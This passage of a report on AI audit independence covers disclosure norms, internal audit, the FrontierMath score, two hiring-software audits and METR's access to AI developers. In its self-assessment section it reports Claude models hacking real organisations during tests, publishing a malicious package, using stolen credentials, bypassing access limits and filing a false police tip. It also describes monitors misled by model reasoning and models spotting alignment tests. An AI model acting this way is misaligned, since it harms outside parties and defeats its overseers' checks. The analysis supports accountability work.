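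Adan and colleagues criticise such standards because organisations that already have the necessary infrastructure have done most of the drafting. The standards may therefore rest on assumptions that do not hold for evaluators with fewer resources. Adan and colleagues also want evaluators to be able to continue their work without a provider's consent. Kenya's researchers received credit as co-authors of the joint test, but no public document gives them a right to rerun it or reuse the tools. A company could also commission ten evaluations that all meet a standard and publish only one, because the standard applies to each evaluation separately.

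### Telling correction from influence

Auditors have good reasons to show a company their draft. The company may know that the auditors misread a log, or that a paragraph contains working instructions for an attack. It may also want to protect a training method that has no bearing on the conclusion. Draft review can also lead to more access. After earlier versions of the report on the Hugging Face break-in revealed limitations, OpenAI agreed to two more visits so that the investigators could address them.

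As with refusals of access, though, a legitimate request can look like a self-serving one. A developer that asks the auditor to delete a description of how its monitoring failed may be trying to keep attackers from exploiting the weakness, or to avoid embarrassment. The test is whether it would have made an equivalent request about a favourable finding. Readers cannot observe this, so they need procedures that show how the developer influenced the report.

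One safeguard is to fix the pass mark beforehand. Suppose the consultancy and the vendor agree, before testing, that the ranking software fails if women's pass rate is more than five percentage points below men's. If the gap turns out to be eight points, the vendor cannot quietly argue for a limit of ten. *PREP-Eval v1.0*, a protocol for AI evaluations, uses pre-registration partly so that others can see whether the analysis influenced a later change of goals. This works for outside readers only if they can see the original plan. It does not help if the pass mark was too lenient from the start, and it does not suit every kind of audit. Nobody could have set a pass mark for the flaw that METR's employee discovered in Anthropic's monitoring system, because nobody at METR knew to look for it. Auditors should report such discoveries too, and label them as unplanned.

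Auditors can also *disclose every change the company requests*, including those they refuse. In its report on the ranking software, the consultancy might state that it received six requests for changes from the vendor, made four factual corrections, removed one applicant's details and refused to delete the results for age. If describing a change would reveal a secret, the auditor can give the type of information removed and say whether the removal affects the conclusion.

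Some existing practice comes close to this. METR (2026) read the unredacted version of Anthropic's report on the sabotage risk from Claude Opus 4.6, and included a section in its review on the redactions in the public version. It later published a second version of the review, with an appendix on its process and the changes from the first. When outsiders reviewed OpenAI's tests of gpt-oss, a model whose weights anyone can download, OpenAI recorded which of their recommendations it had adopted and gave reasons for rejecting the others.

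The strongest protection is a right to publish unfavourable findings, or at least to withdraw publicly. Charnock and colleagues consider a compromise in which a company could block the findings but not an announcement of the audit's purpose and dates. This might persuade hesitant companies to take part, and readers could still count the audits whose findings were withheld. For reviews inside AI companies, they ultimately recommend stronger terms, under which evaluators would keep editorial control and publish detailed reports at least once a quarter. The company would publish its response but could not block the findings.

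It is less clear how readers should treat a report that a company has blocked. Buck describes a dilemma for assessors when information is missing. If they give their best guess, a company with unusually bad results gains by withholding them. If they assume the worst, their ratings become inaccurate and easy for companies to discredit. AI Lab Watch, which rated developers' safety practices, initially gave Google a poor rating on security because Google had disclosed little, and this made the ratings less credible to some people at Google DeepMind. Assessors could avoid part of this problem by publishing their best estimate alongside a separate grade for disclosure.

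### How much an auditor should disclose

Auditors who are free to publish everything still have to decide what to leave out. The Canadian AI Safety Institute's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, which the UK AI Security Institute calls a case for maximum transparency, recommends openness by default. At a minimum, evaluators should state the purpose and method of the test, the exact model and its settings, the limits and uncertainty of the results, and any conflicts of interest.

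The uncertainty in a score can matter as much as the score itself. In an example from the Canadian AI Safety Institute, a model answers 83 of 100 questions correctly. The 95% confidence interval, which indicates how it might do on similar questions, runs from 74% to 89%. If the pass mark were 80%, a company could truthfully announce that its model had passed with 83%, even though the result would also be consistent with a model that usually scores below 80%.

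The institute accepts three main reasons for withholding material: dangerous information in the test data, accounts of jailbreaks that would help people misuse the model, and the risk that developers will train later models on published questions. Developers could generate similar questions even from a released sample, so evaluators have to withhold a large share. The institute recommends that evaluators give sensitive details to governments and other trusted bodies, report vulnerabilities to the developer, and tell the public how they built and checked the dataset.

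Companies request many redactions to protect commercial secrets, which is not one of these reasons. The argument for allowing such redactions is that companies will show auditors more if less of it becomes public. In METR's study, four companies shared their most capable internal models, including the models' raw chains of thought, and they would probably have refused if METR had been obliged to publish all its evidence. Buck uses "evidence-laundering", without meaning it as a criticism, to describe publishing conclusions based on private facts that the report leaves out. He adds that companies have more to lose from sharing information when a report makes them easy to compare.

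Readers of a redacted report, such as METR's study of Anthropic, have to trust the auditor's judgement, so the auditor's independence matters more when less evidence is published. In its summary of a discussion among evaluators, the UK AI Security Institute called what to share an open question.

The two positions conflict less over the facts that readers need to interpret a report. A company may have good reason to keep its training methods secret, but it would rarely lose a trade secret by revealing that an audit took place, who set the pass mark, or how many changes it requested to the report. OpenAI's 2026 guidance calls for evaluators to publish many technical details, including the claim they tested, the budget and their checks for misleading scores, but it does not address who may edit or block the report.

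## Low independence: companies assessing their own systems

When a company assesses its own AI system, it picks the assessors, pays them, sets their questions and decides what to publish. Most assessments start this way, because outsiders rarely know about a system until the company announces it. The findings may well be accurate, but outside readers have few ways to check them.

### The three lines inside an AI developer

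According to the Frontier Model Forum, internal teams at the leading developers usually assess a new model in two stages. They first test whether the model has crossed a capability threshold, such as the ability to substantially help someone make a biological weapon. If it has, the developer adds safeguards, tests how well they work, and decides whether the remaining risk is low enough to continue training or release the model.

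The people who build a model often run many of these tests themselves. Schuett (2023), in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, warns that they have strong incentives to release quickly, so they may play down a worrying result without realising it. Companies use the three lines of defence to correct for this, by having people who did not build a product check the work of those who did:

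| Line | Who belongs to it | What they see | Whom they report to |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Researchers and engineers who build and test the model | The model, raw test results and each other's doubts | Research and product managers |
| Second | Risk, security and compliance staff | The first line's results and how far it follows company policy | Senior executives |
| Third | Internal auditors | In principle everything, but often after the event | The board of directors, usually through its audit committee |

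Suppose the engineers find that a chatbot gives usable attack code in 4% of attempts. A risk officer in the second line compares this figure with company policy and tells senior executives whether it is acceptable. An internal auditor checks whether the test measured the danger well and whether the executives followed the policy after seeing the result. In Schuett's account, the chief risk officer reports the size of a risk to the board, and the head of internal audit tells the board how reliable that estimate is.

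The third line is more independent than the first mainly because it reports to the board. Most outside directors work part-time and depend on executives for information, and executives may tell them what they seem to want to hear. An auditor who reports to the board has no product to launch and does not need the approval of the executives she criticises, whom the board can dismiss.

Senior managers can still capture internal audit, as Schuett acknowledges, and might do so by controlling its budget or its staff's promotions. Internal auditors also write their reports for the board, and companies seldom publish them. A thorough internal audit may therefore give only the board good reason for confidence.

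Some leading developers may not have had a third line. Schuett, relying on public information, found no sign that they had set up an internal audit function or appointed a chief risk officer. Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025), in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, later found little evidence that anyone was providing assurance about how these companies were run, rather than about how particular models behaved.

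Gomez and colleagues argue that internal auditors should examine both a company's models and how the company governs them. Findings about a model go out of date sooner than findings about who has the authority to stop a release. At the pace the paper cites, a developer releases a major model about every 110 days, or more than three times between yearly audits. Auditing governance also requires expertise that is easier to find, but auditors can't tell from written policies alone whether staff follow them.

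A company can also hire an outside firm to do its internal audits. This makes the auditors less dependent on the company's managers but exposes more secrets. Gomez and colleagues favour having an employee lead the audits, bring in outside specialists, and decide how much each one needs to see.

### What insiders do best

Bogen notes that even campaigners for strict AI rules want companies to assess their own systems before launch. An engineer who finds that a chatbot gives out attack code can change a safeguard, repeat the test the next day, and keep the change only if it works.

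Insiders are also better placed to find causes. The vendor's engineers could retrain the ranking software without data on career breaks and see whether women's scores rise. A university group submitting fictitious applications might discover the gap but would have to guess the reason.

Self-assessment also produces records. If the company keeps them, an internal auditor can check the engineers' test results a month later, and a court can demand them years later. This makes low-independence work useful even to people who don't trust it.

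### How favourable results get selected

A company can bias an assessment before anyone runs a test. Bogen warns that organisations that design their own tests may choose the methods most likely to produce a good result. For example, a vendor of hiring software could compare only the overall pass rates of men and women, which can be equal even when the software steers men towards warehouse jobs and women towards care work. The vendor would have no bad result to hide, and fixing the pass mark in advance would not help, because the chosen measurement would not detect the steering.

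Companies also often fail to act on negative findings from internal evaluations, according to Jones and colleagues (2024), cited by Bogen. Staff may need permission from senior managers to investigate a problem, or even to tell colleagues about it. A manager can also agree that a finding is correct but decide that the risk is within the company's tolerance, even though other people would suffer the harm.

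Lawyers sometimes discourage staff from writing findings down, because regulators or people suing the company may later demand the documents. Bogen also mentions companies that resist such demands in court and cites a 2023 order sanctioning Facebook in a privacy case. An engineer who reports a flaw by phone may still get it fixed, but nobody can later check what she found or how long the company took to respond.

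*Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) compares what developers and outsiders publish. It covers the reports that developers released with 186 models, and 248 later sources, most of them by outsiders. It scores each for detail on seven subjects, including bias, privacy, environmental costs and the working conditions of people who label data. A score of 0 means no mention of the subject, 1 a vague mention, 2 a concrete result with little explanation, and 3 enough detail to interpret the result properly. Developers' release reports averaged 0.77 and outsiders' evaluations 2.64.

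The true difference is probably smaller, because Reuel and colleagues found the outside studies by searching for each subject. A paper about bias will give details about bias, while a developer's report has to cover the whole model. The scores also measure how much a source explains, so a detailed evaluation could score 3 and still be wrong.

Some companies report less than they once did, which is harder to explain away because they had already shown that they could report more. Developers' average score for environmental costs fell from 2.25 for models released in the third quarter of 2022 to 0.18 for those released three years later. Different companies released models in those two quarters, but Reuel and colleagues also found declines within individual companies. Meta, for example, published detailed bias evaluations with its early models but only vague mentions of bias with its latest.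 In one of ten interviews with people at model developers, a participant said of bias that, in the current political climate, "it's something we downplay".

Some gaps have more innocent causes, such as a lack of good methods for measuring privacy risks. Outsiders cannot fill every gap. Only about 8% of developers' reports included any information on the working conditions of data labellers and content moderators. Outsiders published almost nothing on the subject, since only the companies know whom they hired and on what terms.

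### The FrontierMath score

OpenAI's results on FrontierMath show that a developer's announced score can differ widely from an outsider's even when neither is fabricated. FrontierMath is a set of very hard, mostly unpublished mathematics problems created by Epoch AI. On 20 December 2024, OpenAI announced that its forthcoming model o3 had solved about 25% of them, when no other model had solved more than 2%. Epoch tested o3 after its public release in April 2025 and found that it solved about 10%.

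| | OpenAI's result | Epoch AI's result |
|---|---|---|
| Date | December 2024 | April 2025 |
| Score | About 25% | About 10% |
| Version of o3 | Before release | Public |
| Settings | OpenAI's own, with a lot of computing power | Epoch's own, possibly with less computing power |
| Number of problems | 180 | 290 |

The different problems can explain only part of the gap. A score of 25% on 180 problems means 45 correct answers. If Epoch's larger set had included all 180 problems and o3 had failed every new one, o3 would still have scored about 16%. The rest of the gap probably came from differences in the model and the settings. OpenAI staff said they had optimised the public version for speed and everyday use. The ARC Prize Foundation, which had tested the earlier version on a different benchmark, also said the public model was different.

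OpenAI had disclosed some of this when it announced the score. It said it had used aggressive computing settings, and its chart included a lower figure close to the one Epoch later obtained. But most people remembered the 25%, and a customer who expected that performance from the public product would have been disappointed.

OpenAI had also paid for the benchmark and had access to most of the problems and solutions, under a verbal agreement not to train on them. Few people knew about the funding before the o3 announcement, after which Epoch acknowledged it in a revised version of its paper. Some of the mathematicians who had written problems had not known about it. Epoch said its contract had prevented it from disclosing the arrangement earlier, and admitted that it should have pushed harder to be open.

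There is no good evidence that OpenAI broke that agreement. Epoch's lead mathematician said he believed the 25% score was legitimate, but that Epoch could not vouch for it until it had run its own test. A reader in December 2024 could not have run such a test, because the problems were private and the model was unreleased. The score might have been correct, but only OpenAI could confirm it, and OpenAI had a financial interest in people believing it.

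### Anthropic's disclosures about its own models

Companies also publish findings that embarrass them. On 30 July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had broken into the systems of real organisations during cybersecurity tests. The models had been told they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left them connected. Android Authority's *Anthropic found Claude hacking real companies during supposedly sealed tests* (2026) reports that Anthropic called this a containment failure, unlike a case in which OpenAI's models had exploited a previously unknown software flaw to escape isolation.

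Anthropic's first search covered about 141,000 transcripts of tests and found three incidents. In August, while assembling transcripts for METR, Anthropic came across a set that the search had missed, which contained a fourth incident from January. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. A first scan looked for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed the 9.2 million transcripts it flagged. This search found the four known incidents again and no others of similar severity.

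On 9 September, Anthropic also withdrew its first explanation. In July, it had called the incidents closer to operational failures, because the models had written in their reasoning that they believed the internet was a simulation. In the worst case, Claude Mythos 5 had published a malicious software package, which 15 outside systems installed, and used credentials from one of them to access a security company's database. Anthropic's researchers reran the model from various points in that transcript, making it clearer each time that the surroundings were real, and the model carried on until the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5 had been reckless and had interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing. It added that it had received no warning of misalignment this severe from its pre-release audit.

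No outsider could have done this work without Anthropic's help. The security company could have detected an intruder in its database, but it could not have read the intruder's reasoning or replayed the attack with different evidence. Anthropic could also compare later models with Mythos 5 in a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models did so about 30% of the time.

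Readers have to take more on trust when Anthropic reports that it found nothing else. The search caught all four known incidents, but a search with only a 50% chance of catching each one would do the same about 6% of the time, so the result does not rule out a search that misses nearly half of such incidents. Anthropic also knew about the four when it designed the search, which probably made them easier to find, and it relied on Claude to review the flagged transcripts. In a separate check, Anthropic found that some of its new monitors would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model's reasoning led them to treat the environment as simulated. The large search did catch that incident, but readers cannot know whether it missed another because of similar reasoning.

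Anthropic has also learned of problems from outsiders. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a company risk report that corrected the previous one. The article also covers an outside tip in April 2026 that led Anthropic to confirm that a few contractors had exploited a flaw to use its models for unassigned work. The flaw had been exploitable for several weeks. Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning about it, but its access to its own systems had not revealed it sooner.

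A month after the September disclosure, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described less serious behaviour. Claude had exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted sensitive forms on real websites, and got around restrictions to reach data that required a fee or an access token. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic judged that the cases had "minimal real-world impact". It did not name the organisations, both because they had asked it not to and to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. Those are good reasons, but readers cannot ask the organisations whether they agree about the impact.

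One affected organisation, the Philadelphia police, did speak publicly. On 18 July, Claude Haiku 4.5 was performing example tasks on randomly selected webpages when it filled in a form on a Philadelphia police website, indicating that it might have information about an unsolved murder. The police learned of this only when Anthropic told them on 7 October, 81 days later, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). They then found the tip in the website's records, marked as spam, and confirmed that nobody had forwarded it to officers.

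The police already had the tip, but only Anthropic could have known that an AI model had written it. *Police Furious After an Anthropic AI Model Submitted a Bogus Tip* (Landymore, 2026) drew attention to the months of silence. If the website had not marked the tip as spam, detectives could have spent that time following a false lead. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that Anthropic has since cut off live web access for its internal evaluations, which reduces the risk of a repeat during tests. But a company that investigates itself also decides how soon to warn the people affected, unless a law or contract sets a deadline.

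### Which claims a self-assessment can support

A company's admission that its system did something harmful is usually believable, because the company has little reason to invent it. Readers can therefore be confident that Mythos 5 uploaded the malicious package, but they should be less confident in the company's account of how severe the incident was or what caused it, since Anthropic changed its mind between July and September.

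Admissions that also advertise a product are an exception. When a developer announces that its model is dangerously good at hacking, it is also telling customers and investors that the model is powerful. Readers should treat such a claim more like the FrontierMath score, and ask which version the developer tested, with what settings, and whether anyone else can repeat the test.

Self-assessment can also support decisions within the company. If the vendor's engineers find that their ranking software gives unfairly low scores to applicants over 60, they can start fixing it without waiting for a consultancy to confirm the result. If the vendor publishes the finding, an employer can also reasonably act on it, for example by not using the software for older applicants.

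The employer should not rely in the same way on the vendor's statement that it tested for age discrimination and found none. Even if true, that statement is weak evidence, because the vendor chose the test and might not have disclosed a bad result. Claims that a risk is acceptably low, or that a search found every incident, have the same weakness. An honest internal team may have good grounds for such claims, but outsiders cannot distinguish its report from a less careful team's.

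A company can make its claims easier to check by publishing the evidence behind them. Anthropic released the full transcript of the Mythos 5 incident, so other researchers can read what the model did and dispute the company's interpretation. They can't do the same for the other transcripts Anthropic searched, including any that its filters missed.

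## Medium independence: outside assessors working by agreement with the company

A company that wants outsiders to believe a claim about its AI system can invite someone else to check the claim. How much readers should trust the result depends on the terms of the agreement. Two 2020 audits of hiring software make a good comparison because both concerned the same legal test.

That test is the *four-fifths rule*, which US regulators use as a practical sign of discrimination. Software fails it if any group's pass rate is less than four-fifths of the highest group's rate. If 75% of men and 70% of women pass, the ratio is 0.70 / 0.75, or 0.93, which is above 0.8, so the software meets the rule.

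### ORCAA's audit of HireVue

HireVue sells software that scores job applicants on recorded video interviews and short games. In April and May 2020, the consultancy O'Neil Risk Consulting and Algorithmic Auditing (ORCAA) examined one use of it, a set of ready-made assessments for early-career applicants. The software scored applicants on qualities such as communication and problem solving, then ranked them. Employers interviewed those at the top, rejected those at the bottom and had a person review the rest.

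ORCAA's staff read documents that HireVue supplied and asked people how the software could fail them. They spoke to HireVue's own teams, a client, a fairness researcher, and organisations representing minority and neuro-atypical applicants. ORCAA and HireVue then discussed which concerns were most pressing and what HireVue would do about them. The main finding in ORCAA's *Description of Algorithmic Audit* (2020) was that the assessments "work as advertised with regard to fairness and bias issues".

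The evidence for this was thin. *Auditing employment algorithms for discrimination*, a comparison of the two audits by the US think tank Brookings, points out that ORCAA did not analyse HireVue's data independently or evaluate its models directly. ORCAA relied on HireVue's description of its own checks. In the main one, HireVue took a ratio above 0.8 to mean there was no evidence of a practically significant gap, as long as the sample had at least 400 people and each group at least 50. But if 45% of a group of 50 pass, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 31% to 59%. If the most successful group passes at a rate of 50%, the rule requires at least 40%, so HireVue could record a ratio of 0.9 for software that breaks the rule. HireVue ran other checks too, but an auditor would have needed the data to find out how often this happened.

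The interviews helped HireVue find a problem. Its software set aside about 5% of videos for a person to score because they contained too little material. An analysis prompted by the audit found that this rate differed between ethnic groups, mainly because minority applicants more often gave very short answers such as "I don't know". HireVue started scoring these answers by algorithm, which closed the gap in how often applicants went to a human reviewer. Closing that gap doesn't show that the algorithm scores short answers fairly, and ORCAA relied on HireVue's own account of the status of this and the other remedies.

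Readers could easily have overestimated the audit's effect and scope. Fortune's *HireVue drops facial monitoring amid A.I. algorithm audit* (2021) reported the audit alongside HireVue's decision to stop analysing applicants' faces, but ORCAA noted that HireVue had begun phasing this out before the audit. HireVue's press release (2021) called the audited assessment "a representative use case", but ORCAA had written that it was not necessarily representative of HireVue's business, partly because ORCAA had encouraged HireVue to pick a challenging one. The audit left out the assessments that HireVue builds for individual clients, and Brookings thinks it missed the types of model most likely to be biased.

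### Northeastern University's audit of pymetrics

The start-up pymetrics asked a client's best employees to play 12 games, trained a model on how they played, and recommended job applicants who played similarly. The start-up claimed that every model it released satisfied the four-fifths rule. *Building and Auditing Fair Algorithms* (Wilson, Ghosh and colleagues, 2021) describes how researchers at Northeastern University tested this claim in the summer of 2020.

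The auditors received pymetrics' source code, internal documents and the records of seven completed client projects, one of them with its full data. They did not tell pymetrics which tests they would run, and when they needed technical help, they avoided explaining why. However, they did all their work on a virtual machine that pymetrics provided, so keeping the tests secret depended partly on pymetrics not looking at their work there.

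The auditors first confirmed that the code calculated the ratio correctly and did not use race or gender as an input to the model. Then, acting as a dishonest client, they supplied distorted data about employees to see whether pymetrics would unknowingly release a biased model. Every path through the code led to the fairness test, and they could not produce a biased model that the test failed to flag.

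The auditors found that nothing in the software prevented a pymetrics data scientist from skipping the fairness test and releasing a model anyway. To prevent this, the company relied on a checklist of more than 100 questions and a review by a second data scientist, which the auditors considered reasonable protection.

The auditors also checked whether the way pymetrics handled missing data undermined the test. When a player skipped part of a game, pymetrics filled the gap with the median value for all players. But some groups had more missing data than others, and groups often played differently, so the median might have misrepresented some of them. The auditors repeated the analysis with other ways of filling the gaps and found that the results barely changed. Reading pymetrics' documents could have raised this concern, but the auditors had to rerun the analysis to learn whether it affected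 the results.

| | ORCAA's audit of HireVue | Northeastern's audit of pymetrics |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence | Documents and interviews | Documents, code, data and a live demonstration |
| Choice of systems | HireVue chose one use case | Pymetrics supplied seven projects, five of them picked at random |
| Choice of tests | No independent tests of data or models | Auditors chose them and kept them secret |
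| Payment | HireVue paid; ORCAA's report does not give the fee | Pymetrics paid the university before seeing the results; the budget is public |
| Contract | Not included in ORCAA's report | Public |
| Publication | HireVue put the audit behind a non-disclosure agreement | Auditors could publish anything except code, data and internal manuals |
| Main result | Assessments "work as advertised" | Standard process applies the four-fifths rule as claimed |

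The Northeastern researchers could also have published a bad result. Their contract gave pymetrics 30 days to fix any problem before they discussed it publicly, and let the company review their documents, but the auditors had the final say over the text. Wilson published the contract, the budget and a lightly redacted copy of the final report on his page *Algorithm Audits*, so readers can check most of these terms. ORCAA's report does not show whether HireVue could have blocked an unfavourable conclusion.

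Brookings notes that the academics had other sources of income, whereas ORCAA depended directly on such work. This may explain some of the difference in quality, but differences in skill, time and what each company was willing to share may also have contributed. Two audits are too few to separate these causes.

### What critics said about the pymetrics audit

In *Confronting Power and Corporate Capture at the FAccT Conference* (2022), Young, Katell and Krafft used the pymetrics audit as their main example of research with a conflict of interest. Pymetrics had funded the audit, and four of the audit paper's eight authors worked for the company, including its chief executive. Wilson sat on the executive committee of the conference that accepted the paper. Young and colleagues doubted that anyone would have submitted the audit paper if the results had contradicted pymetrics' claims.

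Wilson and his team wrote the final audit report alone and had a right to publish it whatever it contained. They and pymetrics agreed to write the paper together only after the audit. The auditors could have published a damning paper without pymetrics' executives, though Young and colleagues are probably right that the executives would not have put their names to one. Joint authorship was still a mistake if the aim was to look independent, because pymetrics contributed to the background and discussion sections and readers cannot see who shaped them.

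Their objection to the scope is harder to answer. Before starting, the auditors agreed not to question pymetrics' choice of the four-fifths rule and not to examine combinations of race and gender. With equal numbers of Black women, Black men, White women and White men, a model could pass 60% of the Black men and White women but only 40% of the Black women and White men. Men and women would then both pass at 50%, and so would Black and White applicants. The model would get a perfect ratio of 1 for both gender and race, although Black women passed at only two-thirds of the rate for Black men. The audit could not detect this kind of discrimination. Pymetrics wanted to leave out such combinations because US regulators did not recognise them, and it worried that choosing a less accurate model to protect these groups could lead to a legal dispute.

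The auditors also did not examine whether the games identify good employees, which they said was beyond their expertise as computer scientists. Software that picked applicants at random would normally satisfy the four-fifths rule too. Young and colleagues write that products like pymetrics's are useful partly because they protect employers against discrimination claims. They add that pymetrics later advertised its product as "independently audited". A job applicant who read that would probably assume someone had checked whether the games were a sensible way to choose staff.

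The sample of projects was also small, given that pymetrics had more than 600 active client projects in the first ten months of 2020. If one in five had used a modified fairness test, a random sample of five would have missed them all about a third of the time. The auditors therefore limited their conclusion to the standard process. They also assumed that pymetrics had given them its real code, although they watched an employee build and release a model as a check. Brookings recommends that auditors generally not assume good faith.

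### Testing the leading AI models

Evaluators of the most capable AI models rarely have a test as definite as the four-fifths rule, so their conclusions depend even more on what the developer lets them see. METR has worked under very different terms:

| METR's work | Access | Control over publication |
|---|---|---|
| Early tests of GPT-4 and Claude | The models, under a non-disclosure agreement | METR had no right to publish |
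| Study of agents inside four companies, early 2026 | The companies' most capable internal models and their raw reasoning | No company could veto the report, but each could redact its own information |
| Review of part of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report | The internal version of the report only | Anthropic could veto or redact the review, and did neither |
| Review with Redwood Research of OpenAI's agent monitoring, July to August 2026 | Three weeks with code, settings, documents and staff | The full report went to OpenAI; METR published a shorter account |
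| Work inside Anthropic, from October 2026 | Continuing access similar to an employee's | Anthropic cannot veto reports but can require some redactions |

METR's researchers called their review of Anthropic's risk report "relatively lightweight" (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*). They made minor changes in response to Anthropic's comments but did not change their conclusions. Because they had seen only the report, they could judge whether its argument made sense but not whether its facts were true.

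The review of OpenAI's monitoring went much deeper. One METR employee and one from Redwood Research spent 21 July to 11 August examining the system OpenAI uses to watch its internal AI agents for misbehaviour. Rein and Kaufman (2026) explain in *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* that they could read the company's codebase, the monitor's instructions and internal documents, and interviewed about a dozen researchers and engineers. They gave OpenAI a 61-page report, and the public account appeared on 22 October, ten weeks after the review ended. METR described the project as a pilot of deep access rather than an attempt at full public transparency.

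OpenAI told METR that it had fixed all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards. METR has not checked this, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR and Redwood Research Report Gaps in OpenAI's Internal AI Agent Monitoring* (2026). The reviewers also did not evaluate changes that OpenAI was already making to the system in July. Their work is therefore good evidence that the monitoring had weaknesses in July, but the only evidence readers have that it has since improved is OpenAI's own statement.

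Companies also decide how long evaluators get with a model. Outsiders had about a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for "appropriate" access, but Charnock and colleagues note that it does not specify what that means. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025), OpenAI gave evaluators of GPT-5 Thinking both early versions and launch candidates. OpenAI's terms also covered helpful-only versions. Early versions let evaluators start before the model is final, but the results may not apply to the version customers receive.

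Some obstacles would remain even with more time. GPT-5.5 often recognised Apollo Research's alignment tests as tests, so Apollo could not conclude from its good behaviour in them that it would behave equally well in ordinary use.

Government institutes depend less on companies for money, but under voluntary agreements they still need developers' permission to test unreleased models. They also work largely to inform governments. AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* describes the UK institute's mission as equipping governments with an understanding of how safe these systems are. A confidential assessment may therefore give good grounds for confidence to the officials who read it, but not to customers or journalists.

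The public knows even less about the US government's approach. The terms of its 2024 agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic are undisclosed. In *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, Marcus (2026) wrote in September that almost nobody knew what was in the framework the government was using to decide which leading models companies could release. The non-profit Protect Democracy requested the records, sued for them and received 132 pages, but Marcus considered the framework only "very partly" revealed. Without knowing the criteria, the public cannot tell what it means for a model to have met them.

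### Oversight or technical help?

METR stated in 2024 that nobody should consider its work with developers meaningful oversight, and Bogen accordingly placed METR's early work at low independence. The Frontier Model Forum (2025) describes similar work as third-party assessment and says it can add "robust methodological independence" to a developer's own tests. Both descriptions can be accurate, because an outsider may choose better tests than the developer's staff would even if the developer decides whether anyone learns the results. Methodological independence covers the choice of tests but not the release of results, and a reader outside the company needs the assessor to be independent in both.

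Grading each piece of work makes more sense than grading METR as a whole. On 15 October 2026, Anthropic announced that a METR team had started work with access similar to an employee's and would publish its assessments. Five days later, METR published its review of Anthropic's August risk report. That review, which METR had agreed to earlier, had low independence by Bogen's standard because Anthropic could have vetoed its publication. The new arrangement comes closer to medium. Anthropic deserves credit for not using its veto, but readers would not necessarily know about a review it had blocked.

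Some critics think that better terms would not be enough. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, SE Gyges (2026) argues that it is not. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of those employees. Gyges argues that under accountants' rules METR as an organisation would probably have to withdraw from assessing Anthropic, because having lived with or dated someone at the audited company would generally count as a conflict. Gyges adds that METR has too few people and that Anthropic can take away any authority it has.

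Stricter rules on personal ties would be reasonable for the people assigned to a particular company, but if Gyges is right, METR might struggle to find enough staff who meet them. METR can find and report a problem, but it cannot order Anthropic to delay a release or give itself the authority to do so.

### Moving evaluators into the companies

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed a more ambitious arrangement on 12 September 2026. In an essay calling on the industry to slow the development of AI capabilities, he said leading companies should give outside evaluators ongoing, employee-like access. The evaluators would check that companies kept their safety commitments, report incidents, and examine how companies train their models as well as the finished products. Two months earlier, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) had found that developers' safety policies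 sometimes lacked genuinely independent audits.

Anthropic began with six METR employees, who have workspace in its offices and use its equipment and internal tools. It is also working with SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture, and is in early talks with others, including Hugging Face. Anthropic's criteria require evaluators to hold no shares in the company they assess and not to depend on it financially or operationally. Accenture sells a wide range of services, so readers would need to know about its other business with Anthropic to judge whether it qualifies. METR takes no money from AI companies but relies on them for free use of their models.

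OpenAI has started its own pilots, with Apollo Research staff for four months and Transluce for six weeks. An evaluator who stays for months can watch how a company reaches decisions and return to a question when new evidence appears, but one who visits for three weeks can do little of either.

Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, reported that METR can publish its conclusions without a veto from Anthropic, but Anthropic can still require it to remove some sensitive information (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*, 2026). Amodei says this right does not cover findings that are merely unfavourable. Chiodo, the Cambridge mathematician, told Krywko that a company which reserves a right to redact has "already lost the game in terms of safety", and Edwards expects decisions about redactions to be political and commercial.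 Chiodo goes too far, because a company could hardly let evaluators publish details that would help someone steal its models. But a company with a legitimate right to redact can still remove a lot of evidence, as the October study of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research shows.

A company's models may also behave differently when assessors test them from inside the company. In August 2026, Transluce reported that leading models respond differently depending on who the user appears to be. The effects were small on average, but the models tended to answer more cautiously and reason at greater length when the user appeared to be an employee of an AI company. Assessors who use a company's internal tools might look like its employees, and so see slightly better behaviour than customers do. They could check this by repeating some of their tests through ordinary customer accounts.

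Amodei compared his proposal to banking, where regulators sometimes station supervisors inside a bank. METR has similar access but less power than those supervisors, because Anthropic could end that access, whereas a bank cannot end its supervision when it dislikes the findings. Ending METR's access would be embarrassing, though, after Anthropic announced the arrangement so publicly. *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (Huo, 2026) also reports doubts about the science of evaluation, which better access will not resolve. Irene Solaiman, head of policy at Hugging Face, said that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter as well.

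### Do companies act on what evaluators find?

Part of Bogen's case for medium independence is that outside checks motivate companies to improve. The Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, published in November 2026, looked for evidence of this. Casper, who led the 2024 paper on black-box audits, and three colleagues collected 449 evaluation reports that government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations published between March 2023 and August 2026, and extracted 1,120 findings about leading models.

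They then narrowed these down to 211 findings, which they classified as adverse results about an identifiable model or developer that might pose a credible hazard under the developers' own published safety policies. Of these, 179 met the researchers' preset criteria for significant risk. For each one, they looked for a specific and proportionate response, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a restriction on access. The company had to have documented the response publicly and linked it to the finding.

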